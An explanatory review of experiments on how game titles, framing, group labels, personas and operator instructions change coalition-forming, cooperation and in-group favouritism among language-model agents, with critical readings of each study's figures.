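# How prompts and personas change the coalition behaviour of language models

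## What counts as a coalition, and which parts of a prompt can change it

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, and picking one. In the past few years, researchers have had these models play economic games and board games and take part in simulated negotiations. When there are three or more players, the models form alliances, break them and leave other players out. How readily they do so depends on the payoffs, as it would for people, but also on wording: the name of the game, the names of the groups in it, the character a model has to play, and the aims that whoever runs the model has written for it.

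It is hard to tell whether a change of wording has changed *coalition* behaviour in particular, because researchers use "coalition", "cooperation" and even "tribe" for quite different things, some of which involve no alliance.

### How a language model becomes a player

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as any autonomous system that perceives its surroundings and acts towards a goal. A language model's surroundings are text, so *agent* here means only a language model that receives a situation in text and chooses actions or messages, often over several rounds.

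Training has fixed the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input text into probabilities, so only the input text differs between players and rounds. An ordinary program assembles that text before every move. The text begins with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions of the operator (the company or researcher who runs the model). Next are a description of the players, permitted actions and payoffs, and a history of earlier moves, results and any messages from other players. The text ends with a request for an action in a set format. The program reads the action from the model's reply, works out everyone's payoff and adds the result to the history for the next round. Used this way, the model resembles a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a learned rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, except that the situation includes every word of the prompt.

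One model can therefore play every participant. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a single language model play three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted. Such players can behave differently only because of the text they are given or chance. A model usually draws its words at random from the probabilities it has computed, so it may answer the same prompt differently twice.

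Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of behaviour does not come from the model alone. They compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible but does not determine it. The comparison leaves open how much the model and other factors each contribute. Experiments can measure this by changing words in the prompt while keeping the weights and payoffs fixed, then counting the resulting actions.

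### Coalition, defection and exclusion

A *coalition*, or alliance, is a group of two or more players, but not all of them, who coordinate for their joint benefit, possibly at the other players' expense. *Defection* is acting against a partner or the group for one's own gain, such as by breaking an alliance. *Exclusion* is withholding membership, help or points from a particular player or group.

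When the rules let players pick partners, the experimenter can count the picks and compare them with chance, which is one half when there are two equally good candidates. To measure exclusion, the experimenter has to compare the points or help an agent gives to different players. An agent that gives four points to each of two players and none to a third is excluding the third, but an agent that gives nothing to anyone isn't excluding anybody.

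Coalitions are harder to define when players can break their promises. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players talk in private pairs, make non-binding agreements, and then submit their orders simultaneously. The paper defines an agreement as one unit from each of two players and the action each unit will take, and a coalition as a set of agreements that the players honour. If a player orders the unit to do something else, the broken promise is visible in the record of moves. The definition also allows one player to hold agreements with several others at once, as Diplomacy players do.

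The difficult part is finding the agreements, since people hint and hedge. Kulkarni and colleagues use language models to identify which territories a conversation concerns, then compare forecasts of a unit's orders before and after the conversation. If the forecast has changed, the two players have probably agreed on something. Because this inference can be wrong, some measured betrayals may be misread conversations.

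Cooperation between two players differs from coalition because there is no outsider. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard test, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. A model that cooperates there has given up a gain for the sake of a joint result, but it has not chosen its partner over anyone else.

There is also no outsider when everyone has to cooperate. In a collective-risk dilemma, players pay into a common pot out of their own endowments, and if the pot misses a target, they all risk losing what they kept. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies such games among recent models. When partners paid fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models paid, while the level of risk, alone or in interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%.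 Groups that included Grok 4.20, the most generous contributor, reached the target in the great majority of games, but Grok 4.20 earned less than the other models in its groups. A single partner who stopped paying in the final round could make a group miss the target even if all the other members had paid their fair share. That partner has defected and harmed everyone else, but no subgroup has formed against anyone.

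The voting rule alone can decide which of these an experimenter sees. Ali also reports an earlier study in which GPT-4.1 played a dozen games of conflicting interests with two variants of the messages. When a majority was enough, 15 of the 24 offers passed, each at the expense of one group. When the vote had to be unanimous, only two passed, and both left every group better off. Counting only agreements would overlook these losses and make the model look far more cooperative under majority rule. The 15 majority agreements look like coalitions, but two representatives who each vote for their own gain need not have coordinated.

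### The "Lord of the Flies" study

Agents that merely act alike can produce the same totals as agents that act together. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports that "tribalism" emerges among AI agents and names the effect after *Lord of the Flies*, William Golding's novel about stranded schoolboys who split into hostile groups. By the definition above, it is doubtful that these agents formed any coalition.

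The game is a version of the El Farol Bar problem, in which people decide each evening whether to visit a bar that is unpleasant when crowded. Three or four agents simultaneously choose whether to request one unit of a shared resource with a capacity of one or two units. If requests stay within capacity, agents that made a request gain a point and the others lose one. If requests exceed capacity, the system is overloaded, and agents that made a request lose a point while the others gain one. A run lasts 30 to 100 rounds, and each agent sees the number of requests in roughly the last five to ten rounds, along with its own results. The agents cannot communicate. They do not know one another's identities, prompts or strategies, and they are not told that the other players are language models.

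Mori and Johnson derived the "tribes" in a later step. They pooled 154 agents from 43 separate runs and described each by five numbers, including how often it requested the resource, its longest spell without it and how often it contributed to an overload. They then applied k-means, which sorts items into a preset number of clusters with similar values. They set the number to three and named the resulting clusters Opportunistic (48.1% of agents), Aggressive (27.3%) and Conservative (24.7%). Because the agents were pooled across runs, two members of the same tribe may never have been in the same game.

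The published figures show little sign that agents coordinate without talking, which they could do, for instance, by taking turns in response to the attendance record. For groups of three agents with identical personalities, Mori and Johnson compute a diversity score that equals 3 when the agents' choices are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. The scores run from about 2.88 to 2.98, which corresponds to a typical correlation of roughly 0.06 to 0.14 between two agents. The language models' choices were no more correlated than those of the coin-flipping control, which scored 2.80.

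Mori and Johnson warn that the score is not very informative for agents that request almost every time, because their requests hardly vary. But the overload in that case can be explained without coordination. Three players who each independently request four times in five will overload a one-unit resource in 89.6% of rounds, and three agents with an "optimist" personality overloaded it in 89.0%. Mori and Johnson instead attribute the overload to similar reasoning, which makes agents move together. They correctly state that if every pair of N agents has correlation ρ, the variance of total demand grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. But with three agents and correlations as small as these, that factor is at most about 1.3.

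Joint benefit is also missing. Opportunistic agents requested the resource in 84.5% of rounds but mostly didn't get it, because others were requesting it too. Three of them requested it in every round and never got it. Conservative agents went without it for an average of 73.5 rounds at a stretch, but they were holding back by themselves, and no one was keeping it from them. The prompt had often told them to hold back, since 58% of the agents with a "risk-averse" personality ended up in the Conservative cluster.

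What the study does offer is evidence about personality prompts. When all three agents shared one personality and the capacity was one unit, overload came to:

| Personality given to all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25.0% |
| Contrarian | 70.0% |
| Trend-follower | 81.0% |
| Optimist | 89.0% |
| None (three coin flips) | 50.0% |

A few sentences of description raised the overload rate from about that of a well-calibrated lottery (25.9%) to nearly 100%. These groups all used the larger models in the study, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so nobody knows whether smaller ones respond as strongly. The headline finding that larger models do worse (72.5% overload against 53.8%) is weaker because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs also differed in personalities and in how the experimenters added randomness.

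### Three players and ten points

A small example shows why wording could matter even to a player who reasons perfectly. Three players may split 10 points if any two of them agree on the split. A player alone gets nothing.

Call the shares *a*, *b* and *c*. For a division to last, no pair may be able to do better by walking off together. Any pair can take the whole 10, so a pair that currently holds less than 10 can always find a split that gives both of its members more. A lasting division therefore has to satisfy three conditions:

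- *a* + *b* ≥ 10
- *a* + *c* ≥ 10
- *b* + *c* ≥ 10

Adding them up counts every share twice, so 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 30, and the three shares must total at least 15. There are only 10 points, so no division satisfies every pair.

When the game is played, the bargaining can go on indefinitely. Suppose the first two players agree on 5 each. The third, who has nothing, offers the first player 6 and keeps 4. The second then offers the third an even split, which beats 4. That leaves the first player with nothing, and he can offer the second 6. Whatever the agreement, some pair of players would both gain by breaking it. *Game Theory* (Narahari, 2012) gives the same proof for a prize of 300, where satisfying every pair would take 450. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on by itself the *core*, and in this game the core is empty.

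In the fully symmetric game, the payoffs determine neither who forms the alliance nor how they divide the points. Small changes to the rules can settle one of these questions. If only the first two players can take the points together, the third has nothing to offer, so the payoffs determine the alliance. If the first player can take them with either of the others, those two underbid each other, and the only division in the core gives the first player all 10. The payoffs still don't determine which of the two becomes the partner.

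When the payoffs don't favour any one alliance, players can use names to choose between them. In a simplified version of the game, each of three players writes down one other player at the same time, and two who name each other get 5 points each. If you expect another player to name you, you can't do better than to name them back. This is true of every pair, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer one of the three possible alliances. But if two of the players are called "Blue" and the third "Green", a Blue player who expects the other Blue to notice the colours has a good reason to name them, even without any fondness for Blues. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to incidental details like these, and the outcomes they single out are called focal points. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* points out that changing the labels doesn't change the game in standard theory,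 though players can use them to settle on one outcome. *Group Identity and Coalition Formation* describes an experiment of this type with people, in which three players divide a dollar by majority rule after the experimenters have given them group identities based on their taste in paintings.

So an agent that follows a label in the symmetric game may not be making a mistake. To tell favouritism from sensible coordination, an experimenter needs a version of the game in which following the label loses the agent points.

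### What an experimenter can vary

Four kinds of change to the text recur in the experiments.

| Change | Meaning | Example in the three-player game |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The way the prompt describes a choice, with the same actions and payoffs | "Divide 10 points" becomes "decide who goes without" |
| Label | A bare name: a *game label* names the whole game, and a *group label* sorts players into groups without any information about payoffs | The title becomes "the Alliance Game"; two players become "Blue" |
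| Persona | An identity, role or personality that the prompt tells the model to adopt | "You are a loyal friend" |
| Operator's instructions | Standing orders about what to aim at or avoid, normally in the system prompt | "Maximise your own points" |

A frame can be a single added line. In Ali's main experiment, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, an offer needed all three votes. Two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, and one also received a count of how many groups would gain under each plan, which it could have worked out from the payoffs. With the count, agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 in 60 games to 31 in 60. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so without the count the proposer did much worse than if it had picked at random. The voters, who never received the count, approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone. The other 83 offers would each have reduced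 one group's points, and that group's representative always voted no.

Frames and labels don't change the payoffs, so an agent that cares only about its points has no reason to respond to them unless a label helps it guess what others will do. Personas and operator instructions can change what the agent is supposed to want. If a model told to be ruthless drops an ally, it may be following instructions, so the result is stronger evidence about obedience than about alliances.

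Real prompts sometimes mix character, instructions and information. The risk-averse persona in Mori and Johnson's study ends by telling the agent that it prefers to stay home when in doubt. This is close to an instruction, because staying home is one of the two moves in the game. The optimist persona includes a forecast that the bar will not be too crowded, which is a belief about the other players. The spread from 25% to 89% therefore reflects all three, and no one can tell from those runs how much each contributed.

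Much of the evidence on wording also comes from games with two players, or from games in which everybody chooses at once without talking, so it is only indirect evidence about coalitions. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) says there is extensive work on two-player games but little on how several language models sort themselves into groups. A two-player experiment can show that a word makes a model more or less willing to betray a partner, but not whom the model would choose as a partner or at whose expense, let alone whether coalition-forming is a stable property of the model. If a friendlier title makes two agents cooperate more often, adding a third player might lead all three to cooperate under that title, or it might lead two of them to cooperate more closely against the third.

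## The name and story of the game

The title of a game can change how people play it even when the rules stay the same. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which they called the "Wall Street Game" for some students and the "Community Game" for others. In the first round, about one third of the Wall Street players cooperated, compared with about two thirds of the Community players. People who knew the students had nominated them beforehand as likely to cooperate or defect, but these nominations did not predict who cooperated. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots, had a similar outcome.

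The usual explanation is that the name changes what players expect of each other. Many people will cooperate if they think the other player will too, and "Community" suggests that the other player, who has heard the same name, is also inclined to cooperate. *Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) found that people cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game" when both players moved at once, but not when they moved in turn. If the name had only made people want to cooperate, it should also have increased cooperation by second players who already knew the first player's move.

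There doesn't seem to be a good test of these two names on language models. To run one, researchers would have to change only the title and ask each model what it expects the other player to do. New names with similar associations would be better, because the models have probably read about the original experiment, and a model that cooperates more in the "Community Game" may only be reproducing a well-known result.

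Experiments on language models have mostly changed the story around the game, often along with its title. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and presented each game in different settings, such as diplomacy or a casual friendship. GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the story and poor at reasoning about the payoffs, while GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 responded to both the story and the payoffs. All three models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

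### A vote on who survives

The widest test of a change in story covers 82 models from 11 families. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked each model to choose between option A and option B in a vote, which they described in two ways:

- **Personal version.** Every living human must choose. If you choose A, you survive. If you choose B and less than 50% of people choose B, you die.
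- **Collective version.** If more than 50% of people choose A, those who chose B die. If more than 50% choose B, everyone survives.

Both versions add that everyone will learn the results of the vote, and both ask what the model would choose if it were a living person. Each model answered each version 20 times, always in a new conversation and without a system prompt. The models chose B in 4.3% of replies to the personal version (70 of 1,640) and in 68.8% of replies to the collective version (1,128 of 1,640). Without refusals and other unusable replies, the figures are 4.5% and 76.5%.

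Wang and Zhang claim that the two versions are logically equivalent because both lead to the same outcomes:

| | At least half choose B | Fewer than half choose B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | You survive | You survive |
| You choose B | You survive | You die |

The two versions are almost equivalent. The collective version has no rule for an exact tie, although the paper's equivalence table assumes that everyone survives one. That gap can hardly explain the results, since even if eight billion people flipped coins, the chance of an exact tie would be around 1 in 100,000. Readers of the personal version also have to infer that B voters live if enough people join them, and readers of the collective version have to infer that A voters are safe when A wins. A careful reader would make these inferences and arrive at the same table from either version. But the personal version spells out the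 guarantee for the individual, while the collective version spells out the result in which everybody lives.

B is also less clearly the option for the good of the group than it looks. If everyone chooses A, everyone survives, because only B voters can die. A vote for B helps only other B voters, by bringing them closer to the threshold. So a model's choice of A in the personal version need not reflect selfishness, and may only reflect the lack of a reason for anyone to pick B. The collective version makes it easier to imagine that many people will pick B, in which case joining them could help save their lives.

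Wang and Zhang describe this as a shift from looking after oneself to caring about collective welfare. A change in what the models expected of others, as in the Community Game, would explain it equally well. If the replies to each version had counted as votes, the 70 voters who chose B in the personal version would have died, and everyone in the collective version would have survived. In both versions, the most common answer was safe for a model whose fellow voters had read the same text. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody asked the models how they expected others to vote.

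The families differed a great deal in how far they moved:

| Family (number of models) | B in the personal version | B in the collective version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (3) | 0% | 100% |
| Llama (7) | 0% | 85.0% |
| Doubao (4) | 0% | 83.8% |
| Kimi (3) | 0% | 80.0% |
| Claude (14) | 0% | 71.4% |
| GPT (18) | 8.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen (15) | 4.7% | 70.7% |
| Grok (3) | 3.3% | 68.3% |
| GLM (8) | 4.4% | 46.3% |
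| Gemini (4) | 0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek (3) | 25.0% | 35.0% |

The Claude figures understate the change, because more than a quarter of the replies were unusable. Every usable Claude reply was A in the personal version and B in the collective version. DeepSeek was the only family without a statistically significant shift.

The ranking of the families is less reliable than the overall result. Wang and Zhang set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words, to 0.1. At that setting, a model's 20 replies are likely to be nearly identical, but the significance tests count them as independent. For DeepSeek, Grok, Kimi and Mistral, the evidence amounts to little more than three models each. Each version also had only one wording, so we can't tell which of the differences between the versions mattered.

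Visible reasoning seems to weaken the effect. Among replies without it, the share of B rose from 5.4% in the personal version to 81.1% in the collective one. Among replies with it, the share rose only from 0.3% to 25.4%. This may be because reasoning helps a model notice that A is always safe. But the comparison was exploratory, and the two sets of replies may come largely from different models.

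Wang and Zhang also propose that isolation makes models more sensitive to framing, because they can't communicate to work out what others will do. Their experiment has no condition in which models communicate, so it can't test this.

### Three descriptions of one prisoner's dilemma

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, come closer to testing what interaction does. They had four models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, both against simple programs with fixed strategies and against a copy of the same model. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the other player nothing. The agents received one of three descriptions of these payoffs:

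- The *canonical* description calls the game a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect".
- The *moralized* description has the agent choose between cooperating fairly with the other person and exploiting them for personal gain.
- The *risk* description calls cooperation safer but vulnerable, and defection riskier but potentially more rewarding.

All three descriptions included an instruction to maximise points. Besides rewording the payoffs, the risk description presents defection as risky, which is doubtful. In a single round, defecting always earns more points than cooperating, as in any prisoner's dilemma, and its worst result here is 1 point, compared with 0 for cooperating. Defection is risky only in that it may provoke retaliation later. Only the canonical description names the Prisoner's Dilemma, which must appear very often in the models' training text,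 so the effect of the name is mixed up with that of the story.

The figures below are the changes in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other. Each condition had 30 games. An asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Change of description | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
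|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical to moralized | +19.3* | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2* |
| Canonical to risk | +4.7 | +3.3* | −7.5 | −6.7* |
| Moralized to risk | −14.7* | +2.5 | +1.5 | −8.8* |

Six of the twelve changes were significant, but only GPT-5.2 moved by more than ten points. Moral language made it more cooperative, hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek V3.2, and if anything made Gemini 2.5 Flash less cooperative. The risk description moved DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in opposite directions. These effects are much smaller than those in the voting study, perhaps because the payoffs here were written out in full every time and the agents had a stated goal.

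The effect of moral language didn't change consistently when the models played against another language model instead of fixed strategies. For GPT-5.2, switching from the canonical to the moralized description changed cooperation by 11.7 points on average against the fixed strategies, and by 19.3 points against a copy of itself. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the change shrank from 5.8 points to 0.8. The other two models showed no detectable difference.

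A change in layout had a much larger effect than any of the stories. Every agent had a persona that told it to maximise its long-term points, look for patterns to exploit in its opponent's behaviour and stay competitive. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when this persona was written in prose, but 23.0% of the time when nearly the same words were in a bulleted list. A table brought cooperation back to about 97%, even though its wording was closer to the list than to the prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 77.7 percentage points less with the list than with the prose, Gemini 2.5 Flash 35.7 points less and DeepSeek V3.2 only 1.3 points less. Since bullet points have no moral content but still changed GPT-5.2's cooperation this much, it is hard to read the model's response to moral language as a sign of its moral attitudes.

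GPT-5.2's cooperation rate also seems to differ by at least 17.5 points between two ordinary ways of writing the rules, almost as much as between the canonical and moralized descriptions. Moral language added 19.3 points, so the model can have cooperated at most 80.7% of the time under the canonical description. In the layout experiment, which also described the game in standard terms and used the same prose persona, it cooperated 98.2% of the time. One difference between the published prompts is that the rules in the layout experiment told each agent that its opponent was another model with the same prompt framing. This gives an agent some reason to expect its opponent to choose as it does, and that kind of expectation may explain the Community Game result. Ye and colleagues did not test the effect of this sentence.

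The same team also wrote a position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They argue that researchers should check whether a simulated result survives small changes to the setup before drawing conclusions about society from it. The two papers are separate works: the position paper describes the other as a separate empirical study, and the empirical study describes itself as an extension. But they shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because they share the same prisoner's dilemma, the same four models and almost the same headline figure for the effect of layout (76 and 75.2 points).

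The two papers do differ on a second simulation, in which 100 GPT-5.2 agents with fixed opinions interact on a social network. In the position paper, showing agents ten posts instead of five significantly increased how much they interacted with like-minded agents, while making them active more often had no significant effect. In the later paper, activity had a significant effect and the number of posts did not. The papers use different statistical tests, but the estimates also changed. The increase in the main measure of like-minded interaction from showing more posts fell from 0.030 to 0.001. Modest effects in simulations like these may therefore not replicate, even when the same team repeats the work.

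### The community project

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems to show that a cooperative story can leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share one pot, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it does best by contributing nothing, although the group does best if everyone contributes everything. Agents could also choose between two groups, each with its own pot. In one of the groups, members could spend tokens to reward or fine each other.

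The standard prompt gave the rules without suggesting any goal or norm. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 93.5% of its tokens under this prompt and 94.0% when the prompt described the game as a "community project". For the reasoning model o1-mini, the share of free riders (agents that contributed at most 5 of their 20 tokens) fell from 69.3% under the standard prompt to 45.7% under the new one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take the results to mean that the framing made no real difference.

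This fits Llama-3.3-70B but not o1-mini, where the number of free riders fell by a third. Even the Llama result is only weak evidence that stories don't affect the model. Llama was already contributing nearly everything and had no free riders, so a friendly story had little room to increase cooperation. A story about ruthless competition would have been a better test, because contributions had plenty of room to fall.

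The drop from 69.3% to 45.7% in contributions of at most 5 tokens doesn't by itself show that the story made o1-mini more cooperative, either. The model tended towards extremes. Under the standard prompt, 69.3% of its contributions were at most 5 tokens and 24.0% were at least 15. Agents could also respond to what others had contributed in earlier rounds, so one game that happened to start well could shift many contributions. A game has 7 × 15 = 105 contributions. The baseline of 69.33% requires at least five games (364 of 525), but 45.7% could come from just one (48 of 105). Whether the drop is real depends on how many games there were and how much they differed.

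The game also gave agents no way to build a lasting alliance. They could not talk, and the experimenters shuffled their identifiers every round, so an agent could reward or fine another for its latest contribution but could not recognise that agent in later rounds. If the story changed o1-mini's behaviour, it affected the model's willingness to contribute to a group, not its choice of allies.

### Simulated people

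When researchers use language models to predict what people would do, a model that responds to the description of a game may be accurate, since people respond to it too. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce experiments in which Americans divide money between themselves and another person after learning which party that person supports. They used pretrained models, which have not been trained further to act as assistants. The prompt gave each simulated participant a long life story and stated the year of the original experiment.

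The two human experiments gave very different results. Democrats gave 0.66 more to a fellow Democrat than to a Republican in the 2014 experiment, and 2.46 more in the 2019 one. Republicans favoured their own side by 0.65 in 2014 and 2.33 in 2019. When given the instructions and year of each experiment, the model Mixtral 8x22B produced gaps of 0.70 and 2.62 for Democrats and 0.60 and 2.37 for Republicans.

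Most of this jump occurred even without the life stories. When Moon and colleagues replaced them with a short list of questions and answers on topics such as age, income and party, the gap for Democrats still rose from 0.26 to 2.15. The model evidently responded to some difference between the two experiments, but the year, the instructions and the mix of participants all changed together, so these figures don't show how much of the rise was due to wording. The original results may also have been in the model's training data, as with the Community Game.

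## Group labels and observed favouritism

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues showed that people favour their own group even when membership is based on something trivial. They sorted participants by, for example, whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and asked them to divide rewards between other participants. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) recounts that each choice set a member of the participant's own group against a member of the other, and that people favoured their own group although membership had no material consequences. Psychologists call this the *minimal-group experiment*, and they call the participant's own group the *in-group* and the other group the *out-group*.

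In the three-player game with two Blues and a Green, a Blue player had a sensible reason to follow the labels, because the colours could help them guess whom the other Blue would name. The experiment removes that reason, since someone dividing money between two strangers doesn't need to guess what anyone else will choose.

### Favouritism when giving is free

Early evidence on language models came from the text they generated. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) compared sentences about in-groups and out-groups and found that 44 models expressed about as much solidarity with an in-group as human writers do on average.

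Models also favour their group when they act. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) split 64 agents into two groups and had them choose among 13 ways of dividing points between two recipients, where more for one always meant less for the other. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents' choices shifted towards the one from their own group, compared with their choices when both recipients came from the same group.

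Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, let 20 agents interact for 500 turns. On each turn, an agent met a randomly chosen partner and could pay a compliment, cooperate, stay neutral, gossip, criticise or offer an alliance. A program converted these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1 and added them to the prompt. Half the agents belonged to group Kappa and half to group Tilon. When the prompt hid the partner's group, trust within groups and between groups differed by less than 0.008 for all six models. When the prompt showed the partner's group, agents trusted their own group more, by 0.014 (OLMo) to 0.100 (Qwen3). Falcon's alliance offers also went more often to members of its own group, by 3.8 percentage points.

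In another version, Lee limited each agent's cooperation and alliance offers to two of every ten turns. Favouritism fell in all six models, slightly in some and substantially in others, although theories of human conflict predict that it rises when resources are scarce. Lee tested statistically only for an increase, so whether the fall was real is untested.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested how gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, divides points between Klee and Kandinsky groups and between nonsense groups assigned by coin flip. Without a persona, naming the experiment in the prompt raised the rate at which the model refused to divide the points from 14.4% to 23.8% for the painters' groups, but lowered it from 19.4% to 10.0% for the coin-flip groups. When the prompt named the experiment and the model had either no persona or an agreeable one, the answers it did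 give allotted its own group an extra 21% to 25% of the pool with the painters' groups and 13% to 15% with the coin-flip groups. Bose's figure for people is about 35%. These averages are hard to compare because they exclude refusals, and the refusal rate differs between conditions.

### What a stake changes

In most of these experiments, an agent loses nothing by giving. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested what happens when giving has a cost, and separated the influence of the label from the influence of past rounds. The experiment has three steps:

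1. Eight agents, with handles such as A1 and A2, join one of two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold.
2. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Its log lists the divisions it made and those in which it was a recipient, along with everyone's group.
3. Each agent then makes a series of one-off divisions between two candidates, with no memory of its other test decisions. The prompts come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether they include the log or show the candidates' groups.

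In the free version, the agent has to give away all ten points. In the version with a stake, it can keep as many as it likes. Chen measures favouritism as the points for the in-group candidate minus the points for the out-group candidate, and defines two differences:

- The *cue effect* is favouritism with the labels shown minus favouritism with the labels hidden, both without a history. It measures what the label does alone.
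- The *history effect* is favouritism with labels and a history minus favouritism with labels only. It measures what the past rounds add.

For gpt-4.1-mini, the stake reduced the cue effect from 6.23 points to 1.84 and raised the history effect from 0.42 to 3.77. The cue effect fell in all twelve OpenAI models where it had been large. With a stake, the history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models and was about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them.

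The two effects add up to the total favouritism of an agent that has both a label and a history. The totals below are sums of Chen's figures.

| Model | Free: cue + history | Total | Stake: cue + history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 + 0.42 | 6.65 | 1.84 + 3.77 | 5.61 |
| gpt-4.1 | 4.86 + 1.22 | 6.08 | 1.55 + 4.76 | 6.31 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 + 0.43 | 10.00 | 2.25 + 7.75 | 10.00 |
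| o3 | 4.46 + 5.29 | 9.75 | 1.27 + 7.21 | 8.48 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 + 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 + 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 + 1.91 | 5.53 | 2.73 + 4.45 | 7.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 + 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 + 0.07 | −0.01 |

For several models, adding a stake mainly lowers favouritism when the model sees only the group label. Favouritism hardly changes when the model also sees a history, so the effect of the history is larger. In the version without a stake, gpt-5.6-terra gives nearly everything to its own side based on the label alone, so a history can add almost nothing.

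The history effect combines greater generosity overall with greater favouritism. With a stake and no history, the models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points. An agent that keeps seven can give its own group at most three points more than the other group. With a history, almost all the models kept less than three points, so the same partiality produced a much larger gap.

The wording of the free task also matters. In a separate check, Chen removed the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way. The share of divisions that gave one candidate everything fell from over half to 25%, although giving was still free. When agents could keep points, that share fell to zero. Chen says these agents kept about four points and divided the rest almost evenly, but the cue effect was still about 2.6. For an agent giving away six points, that effect means roughly 4.3 points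 for one candidate and 1.7 for the other.

### What agents learn from a history

An agent with a history might favour particular individuals who have treated it well, or anyone who shares its label. To find out which, Chen gave the two candidates new aliases so that the agent could not find them in its log. When the labels were hidden as well, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. When the labels were visible, the aliases made no difference in 11 models and changed the result by at most 1.4 points in the others. Agents also favoured newcomers from their own group who had not played with anyone. For gpt-4.1-mini, favouritism towards these newcomers was 3.49 points higher than with the label alone, nearly as large an increase as for familiar candidates.

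Lee found almost no favouritism when labels were hidden, but Chen credits Lee with finding that it persists, and presents the aliases as an answer to Lee. Lee warned that an audit can miss favouritism if it counts agents' actions without checking who receives them.

To see what agents learn from a history, Chen replaced the ten live rounds with scripted ones. In the *polarized* script, each group favours itself. In the *egalitarian* script, everyone splits points evenly. In the *reversed* script, members of the agent's own group favour the other group. Another script keeps the polarized pattern but makes the in-group candidate stingy towards the agent and the out-group candidate generous. The table shows favouritism with a stake and with labels hidden. A negative number means the agent gave more to the outsider.

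| Model | Polarized | Egalitarian | Reversed | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

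Chen concludes mainly from these results that the agents have no fixed disposition to favour their group. An agent with such a disposition should still favour its group after an even-handed history, and should be slow to turn against it. Instead, in every OpenAI model, favouritism almost disappeared after the egalitarian script, and the agents favoured the out-group after the reversed one. Chen adds that repeating training material about Tajfel should not lead a model to favour the out-group. Greater generosity can't explain the change of direction either, so the results from the scripts are better evidence than the totals from live play.

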